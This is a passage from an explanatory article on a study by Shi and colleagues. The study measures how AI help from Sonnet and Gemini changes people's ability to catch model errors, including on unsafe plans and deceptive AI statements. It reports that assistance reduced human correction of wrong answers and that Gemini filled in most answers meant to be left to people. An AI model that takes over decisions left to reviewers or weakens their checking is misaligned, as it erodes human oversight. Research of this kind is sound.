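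For someone whose job is to catch errors, these changes do not cancel out, because a person can improve on the model's answer only by being right when the model is wrong. People could have corrected Sonnet's answer on 12.7% of all questions before they had its help, and on about 7% with its help.

People who saw several possible answers still often failed to correct the AI's errors. On two sets of questions, including one about deceptive AI statements, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on its list was right. In those cases, only 11% of the people who chose from the list picked the right answer on one set, and 16% on the other. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself, so people mostly reviewed its work.

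Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. People with and without help answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference, but other differences between the groups might. "Wrong" also refers to the answer the model gave when it worked alone, which could differ from the help people saw. For example, the models could search the web for some questions when they worked alone, but not when they helped people.

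The results also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's help lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. On unsafe plans, people without help were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. An organisation that adopted either kind of help because it raised average accuracy in its own tests could still miss more of the dangerous cases.

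Users who rely on AI help may also get less practice at checking. In a discussion of research on misinformation, the MIT Media Lab warns that tools that mainly give quick answers may improve people's performance in the moment but weaken their own abilities.

Unaided people's mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes (a correlation of 0.41) than the two models' mistakes overlapped with each other (0.60). The psychologist may therefore add more by checking the draft herself than by asking a second AI tool to check it. If she uses both, she could write down the errors she finds before asking the tool for its own list. That would keep the tool's answers from influencing her first check, though Shi and colleagues did not test this order.
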